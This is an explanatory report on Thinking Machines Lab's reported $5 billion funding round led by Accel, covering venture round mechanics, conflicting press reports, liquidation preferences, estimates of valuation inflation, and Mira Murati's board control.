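# Thinking Machines Lab's $5 billion funding round led by Accel (November 2026)

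## The company and how a funding round works

On 5 November 2026 Business Insider reported, citing unnamed sources, that the artificial intelligence company Thinking Machines Lab was raising $5 billion. According to the report, the venture capital firm Accel was leading the deal, which valued the company at $40 billion before the new money.

Mira Murati, an Albanian-born engineer, founded Thinking Machines Lab and runs it from San Francisco. She was previously chief technology officer of OpenAI, where, according to SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines, led by former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati, raises $2B* (2025), she oversaw the development of ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E. She left OpenAI in September 2024. According to Veeravalli's *Thinking Machines Lab* (2026), she began fundraising less than a month later, when people close to her still saw no clear idea of a product. She recruited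 first, and by February 2025, when she announced the company, she had five co-founders, all from OpenAI, and roughly 30 researchers, 20 of whom had also worked there. The best-known co-founder is John Schulman, who helped start OpenAI and is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines. Four of the six founders have since left.

Thinking Machines Lab says on its website that it aims to make AI systems "more widely understood, customizable and generally capable". It argues that scientists understand the most advanced systems less well as those systems improve, that a handful of laboratories hold most of the knowledge of how to train them, and that customers struggle to adapt them to their own needs. The company promises to publish papers and code, and it emphasizes systems that work alongside people more than fully autonomous ones. It sells Tinker, a cloud service that customers use to adapt existing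 models to their own data. Customers pay according to use, according to Sacra's *Thinking Machines*. The company also releases its own models under the name Inkling.

In the same statement of aims, the company commits to building models at the frontier of what AI can do, which is the expensive part. According to *Mira Murati’s record-breaking $2 billion seed round made the impossible possible* (Hinchliffe, 2025), the company raised its first round because it needed computing power and staff to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which had started years earlier.

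### How a private company sells shares

Shares in a private company do not trade on an exchange, so they have no public price. The company and its investors have to negotiate a price each time it sells new shares, which it does in rounds. The law firm Taft defines a round as a group of investments that differs from earlier and later ones in timing, and often in valuation and the rights investors receive.

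A funding round begins with the price. Founders tell investors how much money they want and what they think the company is worth, and investors reply with what they would pay. Many rounds fail at this stage, as one of Thinking Machines Lab's did. Late in 2025 the company wanted a valuation of $50 billion or more, according to The Next Web's *Thinking Machines is in talks to raise $6bn, The Information reports*, but the talks ended without a deal.

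The company also needs a lead investor, which negotiates the price and terms that the other investors in the round accept. In practice, finding a lead and agreeing on a price overlap, because a price means little until a large investor accepts it. The lead usually puts its offer in a term sheet, a short document that states the sum, the valuation and the main rights that come with the shares. Most of a term sheet is not binding, so either side can still withdraw, including after the lead has examined the company's accounts.

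Lawyers then turn the term sheet into full contracts. Once both sides have signed, the investors must pay the company and the company must issue them shares. They do this at the closing, which is often on the same day as the signing, so people who say that a round "has closed" generally mean that both have happened. "In talks" and "raising" refer to the earlier steps, when the price can still change and the investors may never pay.

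"Valuation" can mean either of two figures, and reporters often don't say which one they mean. The pre-money valuation is what the investors and the company agree the company is worth before the new money goes in. Silicon Legal's *Equity Financing Reference Sheet* (2025) defines the post-money valuation as the pre-money valuation plus the new money.

A hypothetical software firm has 8 million shares. An investor agrees to a pre-money valuation of $8 million, which makes each share worth $1, and invests $2 million in return for 2 million new shares. The firm now has 10 million shares and a post-money valuation of $10 million, and the investor owns 20%. If $8 million had been the post-money valuation instead, the same $2 million would have bought 25%.

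Such a calculation includes more shares than people currently hold. Silicon Legal's definition includes every share that would exist if all options, warrants and convertible notes (contracts that their holders can turn into shares) became ordinary stock. It also includes the whole pool of employee options, even those the company has not yet granted. If 1 million of the software firm's original 8 million shares were in that pool, the founders would hold 7 million, and after the round they would own 70% of the firm rather than 80%.

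Investors in a round usually buy preferred shares, which carry rights that ordinary shares lack. The *Angel Glossary*, a guide to early-stage investment terms, names convertible preferred stock as the most common security in venture capital and ranks its holders ahead of ordinary shareholders. The most important right here is the liquidation preference. If the company is sold or shuts down, preferred shareholders first receive a set sum, commonly the amount they paid. If the software firm sold for only $3 million, the investor would collect $2 million and leave $1 million for everybody else, whereas a 20% holding of ordinary shares would have brought in $600,000. Because the preferred shares are convertible, the investor may instead swap them for ordinary ones, which is better when the sale price is high enough. In a $30 million sale, a 20% holding would bring in $6 million.

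Fast-growing companies usually quote annualised revenue rather than last year's revenue, which is soon out of date. Annualised revenue is recent revenue, often one month's, scaled up to a full year. If the software firm took $100,000 in October, its annualised revenue is $1.2 million, even if it had sold almost nothing before the summer. The figure is a fair measure of the firm's current sales, but a poor guide to the year ahead if October was unusually good or if October's customers do not stay.

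### The seed round of July 2025

Thinking Machines Lab has made public the price of one completed round, its seed round. A seed round is a company's first sizeable sale of shares to outside investors. A year later, Fortune's *Murati’s Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use* (2026) still used the valuation from that round.

For most companies, a seed round is small. In *The oxymoron of Mira Murati's reported $2 billion seed round*, Garfinkle (2025) cites figures from the data firm PitchBook for comparison. The largest seed deal of 2015 was $50 million, and the largest to close in the first months of 2025, for Lila Sciences, was $200 million. The nearest precedent was the $1 billion raised in 2024 by Safe Superintelligence, the new company of OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. Murati's first target was also $1 billion, and in April 2025 Business Insider reported that she had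 doubled it to $2 billion. Hinchliffe calls the resulting round the largest seed round in venture capital history.

Investor demand was strong enough for the company to set conditions. IoT Evolution World's *The $2B Seed Round for Thinking Machines Lab* cites a Business Insider report that investors had to commit at least $50 million. The Information reported, based on documents for potential investors, that the terms would give Murati a board vote outweighing all the other directors' votes combined.

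In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had closed a $2 billion round at a valuation of $10 billion, according to OODA Loop's summary, *Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab closes on $2B at $10B valuation*. On 23 June Bloomberg Law's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025) put the sum at close to $2 billion and specified that the $10 billion was the value before the investment. Its sources named Andreessen Horowitz, one of the largest venture capital firms in Silicon Valley, as the lead investor. The company declined to comment, but three weeks later a spokesperson told TechCrunch that it had finalised the round on 14 July, according to Gülen's *Mira Murati’s AI startup lands massive $2B seed* (2025). On 15 July the company announced that it had raised $2 billion and was worth $12 billion.

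The $10 billion valuation from June was pre-money, and the $12 billion valuation from July included the $2 billion that investors put in. SiliconANGLE mistook the difference for a rise in the price. Together the seed investors bought 2/12 of the company, or about 17%.

The company named seven of them. DealStreetAsia's *No revenue, no product but AI startup Thinking Machines valued at $12b* lists Andreessen Horowitz as leader, followed by:

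- Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, and its competitor AMD
- Accel, the venture capital firm that now appears as leader of the new round
- Cisco, which makes networking equipment
- ServiceNow, which sells business software
- Jane Street, a trading firm

That list was incomplete. Bloomberg Law's sources had also named Conviction Partners, investor Sarah Guo's venture firm. *Thinking Machines*, a page on the website of Lightspeed, another large venture firm, lists a 2025 seed investment that the company's announcement omitted.

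The Albanian state also took part. In June 2025 the finance committee of Albania's parliament approved 1 billion lek for the company. Western Balkans Info Hub's *Albania to Invest €10 Million in AI Startup Thinking Machines Lab* converts this to about €10 million, and The Recursive's *Albanian Government Invests in AI Startup Led by Former OpenAI CTO* to €8.8 million. The government planned to take the money from assets it had seized and confiscated, and to invest it through a state-owned corporation. Sacra lists Albania among the participants in the completed round. Both figures are far below the $50 million minimum that Business Insider's sources reported, so the company seems to have made an exception for its founder's country of birth, or the minimum was less strict than those sources believed.

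When these investors valued the company at $12 billion, it was five months old and had no revenue or product. They based the valuation on their opinion of Murati, the people she had hired and the market the company was entering. The seed valuation is therefore a weak basis for judging the new one. A large increase since then may mean that the company has done well, or that the first valuation was a guess.

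### Why the rise is threefold in some reports and fourfold in others

Journalists have compared the new valuation with the seed round's and reached different multiples. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* first reported the new figure in September 2026, as at least $40 billion before the investment. The Next Web describes it as more than three times the seed valuation, dividing $40 billion by the seed round's post-money valuation of $12 billion to get 3.3. PYMNTS's *Thinking Machines Lab Seeks $1 Billion at $40 Billion Valuation* follows The Information in calling it a fourfold increase, which is based on the seed round's pre-money valuation of $10 billion.

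Comparing the two pre-money valuations, $40 billion and $10 billion, gives a fourfold rise, but part of that rise is money that investors put in. The $10 billion excludes the seed investors' $2 billion, while the $40 billion includes whatever remains of that money and whatever the company bought with it. Comparing the post-money valuations, $45 billion and $12 billion, gives a 3.75-fold rise and has a similar problem, because it counts the new investors' $5 billion as growth.

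The lower figure is the relevant one for anyone who bought shares in July 2025, as the invented software firm shows. Its shares were worth $1 each at both the pre-money valuation of $8 million and the post-money valuation of $10 million, because the firm issued new shares at that price for the money it raised. Suppose the firm then raises a second round at $20 million pre-money, with the same 10 million shares. Each share now costs $2, so the first investor has doubled their money, although the pre-money valuation has grown to two and a half times what it was in the first round.

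The seed investors' shares in Thinking Machines Lab are probably worth less than 3.3 times what they paid, because the company has raised money since. Thinking Machines Lab (2026) announced in March 2026 that Nvidia had made a "significant investment" in it, and according to The Next Web neither company disclosed the amount. Any shares issued to Nvidia or added to the employee pool spread the $40 billion over more shares. If the number of shares had grown by a tenth since the seed round, a share bought in July 2025 would be worth about three times what its buyer paid.

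## What was reported, and whether the round has closed

Almost everything known about the new round comes from journalists citing unnamed sources. By early December 2026, neither Thinking Machines Lab nor Accel had publicly confirmed the $40 billion valuation, and there was no public evidence that investors had signed contracts or paid. The round can therefore be described only as reportedly under way. The reports began a year earlier with a failed fundraising attempt.

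### The attempt of November 2025

On 13 November 2025 Bloomberg reported that the company was in "early talks" at a valuation of roughly $50 billion, according to OODA Loop's *Murati's Thinking Machines in Funding Talks at $50 Billion Value*. Bloomberg's sources warned that the terms could change. They gave $50 billion, $55 billion and $60 billion as possible valuations, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Thinking Machines Aims to Quadruple Valuation to $60 Billion*, so the company and investors had probably not agreed on a price. The company did not immediately reply when PYMNTS asked for comment.

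The Information reported that the company wanted up to $5 billion for research, new staff and computing. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines Lab reportedly seeks up to 5 billion dollars* attributes the valuation of at least $50 billion to a second source. The usual description of this attempt, $5 billion at a $50 billion valuation, therefore combines statements from at least two people, who may have been describing different stages of the negotiation.

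It is also unclear whether the $50 billion the company wanted was a pre-money or a post-money valuation. Bloomberg compared it with the $12 billion valuation of July 2025, which was post-money. The Next Web puts the new price at least 20% below the $50 billion, which is right if that figure was pre-money. If it included $5 billion of new money, the pre-money valuation was $45 billion, and $40 billion is only 11% lower.

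Accounts differ on when the talks ended. The Next Web reports that investors rejected the price in late 2025, whereas *Thinking Machines Lab Seeks $40B Valuation* (Park, 2026) dates the collapse to 2026. The Next Web attributes the failure partly to the departure of senior staff. Bloomberg's and The Information's sources were probably right that the company was in talks, but those talks raised no money, so a well-sourced report of talks in 2026 also deserves caution.

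### Two different sums in September 2026

On 3 September 2026 The Information, citing one "person with knowledge of the fundraise", reported that the company was "in talks to raise at least $1 billion" at a pre-money valuation of $40 billion or more. Accel was "in talks to lead". According to PYMNTS's paraphrase, Accel was considering leading the round and Nvidia had discussed taking part, so neither had committed.

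The Information then revised its article to report a round of $5 billion to $6 billion, with Nvidia supplying about half. The minimum valuation did not change, and Accel was still in talks to lead.

Many other outlets never updated the first figure, $1 billion. The Next Web found that TechCrunch had published it on the afternoon of 3 September, before the revision, and that the news site RuntimeWire had used it the same day. Tech Funding News based a whole analysis on it on 4 September, a day after The Information had replaced it. PYMNTS also put $1 billion in a headline that day, as did Sunil (2026) in *Accel in talks to lead $1 billion funding round for Thinking Machines*.

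Part of the explanation is that headline writers dropped the words "at least". The Information first reported a minimum of $1 billion, which is compatible with a $5 billion round, but the headlines presented $1 billion as the size of the round. The Information's paywall probably contributed too. The page's headline refers to "billions", but the summary supplied to search engines and social networks still has the old $1 billion minimum, so a journalist who checked the original without a subscription could easily have got the wrong number.

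September articles that give the sum as $1 billion rely, directly or indirectly, on The Information's first version, even if they appeared days later. They also tend to understate Nvidia's part, because The Information first reported only that Nvidia was discussing an investment, without giving its size.

The larger sum also fits the company's plans better. In March 2026 the company agreed with Nvidia to deploy at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's computing systems, starting in early 2027. RuntimeWire, which used the $1 billion figure, pointed out that $1 billion is not enough to buy a gigawatt of computing. This makes $1 billion an unlikely total, though it does not prove that the company was seeking $5 billion.

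After the revision, it was still unclear whether the $5 billion to $6 billion included Nvidia's money. The Next Web counts it in the total. Park describes Nvidia's talks, over about $2.5 billion, as separate, and considers it unclear whether that money belongs to the total. If it did not, the company would have been raising $7.5 billion to $8.5 billion. The Next Web's reading is safer because the site describes what The Information's revised version contained, while Forkast, which published Park's article, calls its writers "minds" and seems to produce its articles with software.

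### Andreessen Horowitz as a source

According to The Next Web, Amir Efrati, a reporter at The Information, wrote on X that the new details came from Andreessen Horowitz, which had told its own investors about the round. Venture capital firms mostly invest money from limited partners, such as pension funds, universities and wealthy families, and report to them on the companies they have backed. Neither Thinking Machines Lab nor Accel had announced the round.

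Andreessen Horowitz very likely saw the proposed sum and price, because it led the seed round and was its largest backer. Lead investors normally obtain the right to see a company's accounts and to buy shares in later rounds. A company also usually needs the consent of its existing preferred shareholders before it issues new shares that rank equally with theirs or ahead of them. The firm's actual rights are private, however, and Murati's unusual control of the board may have left it with fewer than normal.

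Andreessen Horowitz was less well placed to know whether the deal would happen, because that depended on Accel and Nvidia. It knew only what they or the company had told it about their intentions.

The firm also stood to benefit from the story. A new round at $40 billion would let it report roughly a threefold gain on its seed shares, and venture firms raise their next funds partly on such unrealized gains. News that Accel and Nvidia wanted to invest might also attract other investors. Both motives would encourage the firm to overstate how advanced the talks were, or to mention the price and leave out the conditions.

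The firm is unlikely to have invented the figures, though it may have been optimistic about them. US law forbids investment advisers to mislead the investors in their funds, and limited partners would remember a $40 billion round that never took place. If the firm told its limited partners that the company was "targeting" $5 billion to $6 billion, a person passing the news to a reporter could easily have left out "targeting".

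Efrati's disclosure is good evidence of what Thinking Machines Lab wanted in early September, but much weaker evidence that it would get what it asked for. Most of the articles that repeated the story depend on The Information, so they add little. TechCrunch is a partial exception. According to The Next Web, TechCrunch had a different source for the company's revenue, so at least one other newsroom was speaking to people who knew about the business.

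### The report of 5 November 2026

Business Insider's report was more definite than the September ones, which had said that Accel was in talks to lead the round and had given a range for the amount and a valuation of at least $40 billion. Business Insider reported that Accel was leading the round, and that the company was raising $5 billion at a $40 billion valuation. Terms tend to narrow like this once a company and its lead investor have agreed on a term sheet, which may have happened here. But Business Insider's sources described the company as still raising the money.

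Both numbers had also ended up at the bottom of the September ranges. If investors had been competing for shares, the price or the sum would more likely have risen. The sources may have been rounding, though.

Business Insider did not name its sources either. They may have been the same people who spoke to The Information, or people who had heard the same briefing, so the agreement between the two reports is weaker confirmation than it looks. Still, the later report indicates that the talks had continued for two months.

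Other outlets repeated the news the next day. On the Russian business site RB.RU, Стаценко's *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* fairly described the company as "preparing to raise" $5 billion. On the Chinese technology site DoNews, *Thinking Machines Lab以400亿美元估值融资50亿美元* wrongly reported that the company itself had announced on 5 November that it was starting a new round. According to a disclaimer under the item, an AI model generated the text.

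The software probably made this mistake because the DoNews item covers the funding and a new model, Inkling 2 Small, in one short paragraph. Thinking Machines Lab announced the model on 5 November, and the software seems to have treated the funding as a company announcement too. Even in the faulty version, the company is only starting a round with a target of $5 billion, so that version is not evidence that the round has closed.

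US companies that sell shares privately usually rely on legal exemptions that do not allow them to advertise the offer to the public, so their lawyers tell them to keep quiet until the money has arrived. This is a reason to distrust any claim that a US company has announced a round before completing it. It also means that a "no comment" reveals little about how the talks are going.

### Has the round closed?

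The research firm Sacra's company profile is weak evidence that the round has not closed. On 1 December 2026, the profile covered the release of Inkling 2 Small, so Sacra had updated it on or after the day of Business Insider's report. It still listed a valuation of $12 billion and total funding of $2 billion. But Sacra had also not added Nvidia's March 2026 investment, which Thinking Machines had announced publicly, so it could just as easily have missed a closing that nobody announced.

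The seed round gives an idea of how long the process can take. According to SiliconANGLE, the company had reportedly been talking to investors since April 2025. It confirmed the round about three months later, three weeks after Bloomberg Law's sources said it was done.

Three months from The Information's report of 3 September 2026 ended in early December, so the new round was not yet late by that standard. It could reasonably take longer than the seed round because it is two and a half times the size and one supplier may be putting in half the money. US merger law can also require the buyer of a large stake to notify the authorities and wait, usually 30 days, before taking the shares. In that case, the investors might sign weeks before closing.

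A month after the first reports of the failed attempt in late 2025, the company had said nothing and the only information came from unnamed sources. The current round looks much the same from outside, so silence in early December 2026 could mean that it is about to close or that it is falling apart. If there is still no sign of a closing by the spring of 2027, the round will probably have failed.

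### How to check for a closing

The simplest proof would be a statement from Thinking Machines Lab, which has confirmed investments twice before. In July 2025 it gave the sum, the valuation and the names of the main investors. In March 2026 it announced Nvidia's investment without giving any figures. A statement like the first would settle nearly everything, while one like the second would confirm that money had come in but leave the $40 billion unconfirmed.

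In such statements, "has raised" or "has closed" means the sale is finished, while "has agreed to invest" or "will invest" means a promise, often with conditions attached. News reports that rely on unnamed sources are less dependable about whether a round has closed. The Financial Times, for example, reported the seed round as closed weeks before the company finalised it.

Form D, a US securities notice, is another place to look. Companies that sell shares privately often do so under Regulation D, which exempts them from registering the sale with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) but requires them to file Form D within 15 days of the first sale. The SEC treats that sale as made once the first investor is irrevocably committed, so the deadline can start before any money moves. Anyone can search the notices for free in EDGAR, the SEC's online database.

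Form D states how much the company is offering, how much it has sold so far, the date of the first sale and the number of investors. If the amount sold is smaller than the amount offered, the company has probably closed only part of the round, which is common when many investors take part. The form does not give the valuation or name the investors, so it could confirm that $5 billion was sold but not that Accel led the round.

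The absence of a Form D proves little. A company can rely directly on section 4(a)(2) of the Securities Act of 1933, which exempts share sales that involve no public offering, and then it does not have to file the form. Some start-ups choose this route to keep a round out of the news. The company must then find an exemption under the law of each state where it has investors, but that is manageable with a few large investors. A company that uses Regulation D can also file late without automatically losing its exemption.

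An EDGAR search can also suggest a share sale that hasn't happened. Brokers and small investment firms often set up a fund to buy shares in one well-known private company, and they may include the company's name in the fund's. The fund files its own Form D, which shows that it has collected money from its investors but isn't evidence that Thinking Machines Lab has sold any shares.

The company's charter would give more detail about the price. To create a new class of preferred shares, a company normally has to amend its charter and file the amendment with the state where it is incorporated shortly before the closing. For most US start-ups that state is Delaware, which sells copies to the public. The amendment usually gives the original price of each new share and the number of shares the company may issue. Analysts can estimate a valuation from those figures, although companies often issue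 fewer shares than the amendment authorises.

The investors' own accounts will take longer. Nvidia is a listed company and publishes results every quarter. Its financial year ends in late January, so accounts covering an investment made in November or December 2026 should appear around the end of February 2027. Nvidia can report its stakes in private companies as one total, but $2.5 billion is large enough that it might name the deal separately. Accel and Andreessen Horowitz are private partnerships and do not publish such accounts, but they may list the investment on their websites, as Lightspeed did after the seed round.

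## What $5 billion at a $40 billion valuation buys

On the reported terms, the new investors would own 11.1% of Thinking Machines Lab. Adding their $5 billion to the $40 billion pre-money valuation gives a post-money valuation of $45 billion. If they invested $6 billion, the top of the September range, the post-money valuation would be $46 billion and they would own 13.0%.

Two uncertainties in the reporting could change the estimated stake more than that extra billion. If Nvidia's $2.5 billion came on top of the $5 billion, the investors would put in a total of $7.5 billion and own 15.8%. If the $40 billion already included the new money, $5 billion would buy 12.5%, but this is unlikely because The Information reported in September that the valuation was "before the investment".

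The seed investors paid $2 billion for a sixth of the company. At a $40 billion valuation, that stake would be worth $6.7 billion, or about 3.3 times as much. The new round would reduce their holding from 16.7% to 14.8%, but its value would still be $6.7 billion because the company would be worth $45 billion after the investment.

Nvidia also invested in March 2026, at an undisclosed price, which probably makes the seed investors' true multiple a little lower. If Nvidia put in a hypothetical $1 billion at the seed round's $12 billion valuation, the multiple would fall to 3.1. If it invested the same amount at twice the price per share, the multiple would be 3.2.

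New options for staff have a similar effect, because the pre-money valuation normally includes them. Suppose the investors asked for new options equal to 5% of the company after the round. Those options would make up $2.25 billion of the $40 billion, leaving $37.75 billion for the existing shares.

### What the investors would receive if the company were sold

A valuation of $45 billion is the price of one new share multiplied by the total number of shares. It does not mean that anybody would pay $45 billion for the whole company. The new investors would pay that share price for only a ninth of the company, and they are the people most willing to pay it. Their shares are also likely to be better than most of the others because of the liquidation preference.

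*A Founder's Guide to Unicorn Creation* (Bartlett, 2023) compares a basic liquidation preference to repaying a loan, except that investors can convert their shares instead if that pays better.

The terms of the new round have not been published, so the table assumes that the new investors can either take the first $5 billion from a sale or convert and take 11.1% of the price. It leaves out the preferences of earlier investors.

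| Sale price | 11.1% of the price | New investors receive | Everyone else receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | $0.3 billion | $3 billion | nothing |
| $10 billion | $1.1 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| $20 billion | $2.2 billion | $5 billion | $15 billion |
| $45 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion | $40 billion |
| $90 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion | $80 billion |

In a $20 billion sale, the new investors would keep their preference and get all their money back, even though the company had lost more than half its value. In a $90 billion sale, they would convert and double their money. The two options pay the same at $45 billion, where a ninth of the price equals the $5 billion they invested. With a standard preference, this break-even price is always the post-money valuation.

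If the company sells for between $5 billion and $45 billion, the new investors receive exactly $5 billion and everyone else bears the whole loss. In the $20 billion sale, the existing shares, worth $40 billion at the new price, would bring in $15 billion, a fall of 62.5%.

Earlier investors have claims too. Fortune (2026) reported that large start-ups often have several classes of preferred shares with layered preferences. If the seed investors also have a right to get their $2 billion back, a $10 billion sale would pay $5 billion to the new investors, $2 billion to the seed investors and $3 billion to the founders and staff. The founders and staff would get 30% of the money despite owning about 74% of the shares in this simplified case. Any money owed to Nvidia for its March investment would leave them with less.

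Ranking matters only if the sale price is too low to cover all the preferences. In a $6 billion sale, if the new investors ranked ahead of the seed investors, they would receive $5 billion and the seed investors would receive $1 billion. If both groups ranked equally, the new investors would receive about $4.3 billion and the seed investors about $1.7 billion.

The preference usually disappears if the company instead goes public through an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares on a stock exchange. Preferred shares normally convert into ordinary ones automatically if the offering is large enough. If Thinking Machines went public at $20 billion, the new investors' shares would be worth $2.2 billion. They could avoid that loss by negotiating a guaranteed return in an IPO or the right to block one at a low price.

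### How far such valuations overstate a company's worth

*Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2017) estimates how much these rights inflate headline valuations. In its sample of 135 American "unicorns", private companies valued at more than $1 billion, post-money valuations were on average 48% above its estimate of fair value.

To build the sample, Gornall and Strebulaev looked for US companies founded after 1994 that had raised venture capital at a valuation above $1 billion since 2004. They found 156 and dropped 21 because their charters were missing or incomplete. Lawyers and law students then read the charters of the remaining 135 and recorded what each class of shares would receive in a sale or an IPO.

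The researchers assumed that the latest investors had paid a fair price for their own shares, and worked backwards to the value of the company. An investor who puts in an amount I at a post-money valuation P, on standard terms, receives the following when the company is sold for X:

max{(I/P) × X, min(I, X)}

The first term is the investor's percentage of the sale price. The second is the amount invested, or the whole sale price if that is less. With I at $5 billion and P at $45 billion, the formula gives the payments in the table above.

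Nobody knows the future sale price, so Gornall and Strebulaev used a method for pricing stock options. In their model, the company's value moves randomly, with a volatility of 90% a year, until a sale or IPO, which happens after four years on average. An IPO becomes more likely as the company's value rises. For any starting value, the model gives the average payment to the latest investors, discounted to the present. The fair value is the starting value at which that discounted payment equals the amount they invested.

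A company whose headline valuation is 48% above fair value is worth about two-thirds of that valuation (1 ÷ 1.48 ≈ 0.68). The median company was overvalued by 37%, and overvaluations ranged from 5% to 187%. Ordinary shares were overvalued by 56% on average, so the gap matters especially to employees who judge their options by the headline valuation.

One of the researchers' worked examples resembles the Thinking Machines round. An imaginary company raises $100 million at a post-money valuation of $1 billion, so the new investors own 10%, and earlier investors have liquidation preferences worth 5% of that valuation. At Thinking Machines, the new investors would own 11.1%, and the earlier preferences would be worth 4.4% of the valuation, counting only the seed round. The table applies the example's results to Thinking Machines' post-money valuation of $45 billion.

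| Terms for the latest investors | Headline above fair value | Fair value if the headline is $45 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: money back in a sale, equal rank with earlier investors | 30% | $35 billion |
| Standard, but ranking ahead of earlier investors | 36% | $33 billion |
| 1.25 times the money back in a sale | 42% | $32 billion |
| Money back guaranteed in an IPO as well | 56% | $29 billion |
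| Twice the money back in a sale | 94% | $23 billion |

Part of the gap comes from counting ungranted employee options as shares in the headline valuation. Without them, the overvaluation on standard terms falls from 30% to 23%.

The gap may be smaller for very large companies. The ten most valuable in the sample were overvalued by 23% on average, which would put Thinking Machines at about $37 billion. But Gornall and Strebulaev calculated that the average for those ten would rise to 74% if their latest investors could block an IPO below the price they had paid. Whether Thinking Machines' new investors have that power could therefore matter more than whether the company raises $5 billion or $6 billion.

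The payments company Square is a useful check on the method because it went public 13 months after a private round. In that round, in October 2014, it sold shares at $15.46 each, for a post-money valuation of $6 billion. The researchers' model put its fair value at $2.2 billion. The IPO price of $9 a share valued Square at $2.66 billion before the money from the offering. The investors from the 2014 round had a guarantee of $18.56 a share, so Square had to give them extra shares worth $93 million.

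The estimate's main weakness is its assumption that the company will raise no more money. Later investors can demand to rank equally with earlier ones or ahead of them, which would make a right to the first $5 billion worth less. *A Valuation Model of Venture Capital-Backed Companies with Multiple Financing Rounds* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2021) added future rounds to the model and applied it to 19,000 companies. Future rounds made little difference to the value of most shares, but they substantially reduced the value of seniority and of rights to receive several times the original investment.

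This objection is relevant to Thinking Machines, which will probably need to raise more money to pay for computing. The rows for seniority and for extra money back therefore probably overstate the gap, while the row for standard terms should be more accurate. If the terms are standard, a reasonable guess at fair value is around $35 billion.

The method can show that one class of shares is worth less than another, but it takes the price of the newest class as given. Its estimate of "fair" value will therefore be too high if Accel overpays, or if Nvidia accepts a high price because Thinking Machines also buys its chips.

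Many venture firms ignore these differences and value all their shares at the latest price. But Gornall and Strebulaev quote a memo by Scott Kupor, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, that describes the firm's valuations as "deliberately more conservative" because they take contract terms into account. The firm's reported gain on the seed shares could therefore be well below 3.3 times.

### Could the company have bought a higher valuation with better terms?

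Investors had refused a valuation of about $50 billion in late 2025, so the company had a reason to defend the headline figure this time. A company can do that by offering investors stronger protection instead of a lower price. In August 2008, after several failed launches, SpaceX promised new investors twice their money back, ahead of all other shareholders. Its post-money valuation rose by 36% from the previous round, while Gornall and Strebulaev estimate that its fair value fell by 67%. They don't accuse SpaceX of manipulation, since it was raising money during a financial crisis and investors may have demanded those terms.

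Bartlett argues that founders usually lose by such a trade. To make up for an inflated price, investors need such large preferences that the founders can expect less money than from a lower valuation on standard terms. Earlier investors often lose too. He thinks most headline valuations are too high for a more ordinary reason, which is that investors calculate the price as if they were buying ordinary shares but receive preferred ones.

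His argument makes unusual terms less likely but doesn't rule them out. A high valuation also helps a company recruit, and Thinking Machines has senior staff to replace. The most important terms to check for in the final contracts are investors' right to get back more than they put in, a guaranteed return in an IPO, and a right to block a low-priced IPO.

### Murati's control

The new investors would probably have much less influence than a one-ninth stake would normally give them. Under the seed terms reported by The Information, Murati's vote on the board would equal all the other directors' votes plus one. *The new extreme in 'founder friendly' deals* (Garfinkle, 2025) cites another report by The Information that the founding team would also hold shares with 100 times the votes of standard shares.

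The board votes on decisions such as appointing the chief executive, issuing shares and recommending a sale. Directors normally have one vote each, so investors can take control of a board by adding enough directors of their own. They cannot do that here because Murati has one more vote than all the other directors combined. With four other directors, she has five votes, and if investors added four more, she would have nine. The board could not dismiss her as chief executive unless she agreed.

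The founders' shares matter when shareholders vote, for example to elect directors, approve a sale or change the charter. At 100 votes a share, a group with 1% of the shares would outvote everyone else combined, 100 to 99. If the founding team owned 30%, the new investors' 11.1% of the shares would carry less than 0.4% of the votes.

However, those shares belong to the founding team, and four of the six founders have left. Companies often arrange for such shares to lose their extra votes when the holder leaves or sells them. Whether Thinking Machines did so is not public. If it didn't, people who now work for competitors may still hold a large block of votes.

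Investors can protect themselves with vetoes. Bartlett notes that preferred shareholders commonly have the right to block certain transactions, such as a sale of the company or an issue of more preferred shares. They usually vote on these separately, so Murati's extra votes would not count. A veto would let investors block a sale they disliked, but not force Murati to sell the company or step down.

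### Would her control survive the new round?

No public report says whether Murati's voting rights would continue after the new round. The original figures come from documents that investors saw before the seed round closed, and the company declined to comment on them. In September 2026 The Next Web wrote that she still controlled the board and warned that new investors would have "limited recourse". It gave no source and was describing the company before any new contracts.

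Such rights normally stay in force until the company changes its charter, which requires votes that Murati reportedly controls. The new investors therefore have their best chance to change them before they pay, when they can make the change a condition of the deal. Garfinkle expects investors to put more conventional rules into the next term sheet if a company has performed poorly. The failure of the $50 billion talks suggests that investors now have more bargaining power than in 2025. But Accel took part in the seed round, apparently on these terms, so it may accept them again. Murati will probably keep control in some form, perhaps with more vetoes for investors.

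The charter amendment for the new round should show whether one director has more votes than the others, because Delaware normally requires a company to put such an arrangement in its charter.

### Should an investor accept it?

Greg Sands of the venture firm Costanoa Ventures told Garfinkle the arrangement solves a real problem, because investors gain board seats with each round until they can outvote the founders and the independent directors. Sands had been investing for 25 years and had seen such a provision only once before, in another recent deal. Justin Stevens of Overlap Holdings said the founder is often in charge anyway, so the rule may only make this official. Investors backing Murati's judgement may also not want other directors to overrule her.

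Don Butler of Thomvest Ventures argued that investors would be risking little for a chance to own part of the next Google or Meta. If the company failed, he thought, a buyer such as Microsoft might still pay one or two billion dollars for Murati and her team, and the liquidation preference would return the investors' money.

Butler's argument was reasonable for a $2 billion seed round but is much weaker now. A $2 billion sale would return at most 40% of the new investors' $5 billion, even if they were paid before everyone else. Much of the founding team that such a buyer would have wanted has also left. And if a large company hired the staff and licensed the technology without buying the company, the deal might not count as a sale under the contracts, so the preference might not apply.

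Nnamdi Okike of 645 Ventures objected that a board can't act as a check on major decisions, including when to sell, if one person can win every vote. The liquidation preference makes disagreement over a sale more likely. On the standard terms assumed above, the new investors would receive $5 billion whether the company sold for $10 billion or $40 billion. If they lost confidence in the company, they would want to sell it quickly, before the price fell below $5 billion. Murati and her staff would have reason to wait for a higher price, and on the reported terms she could refuse to sell.

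## Who is investing, and what Nvidia gains

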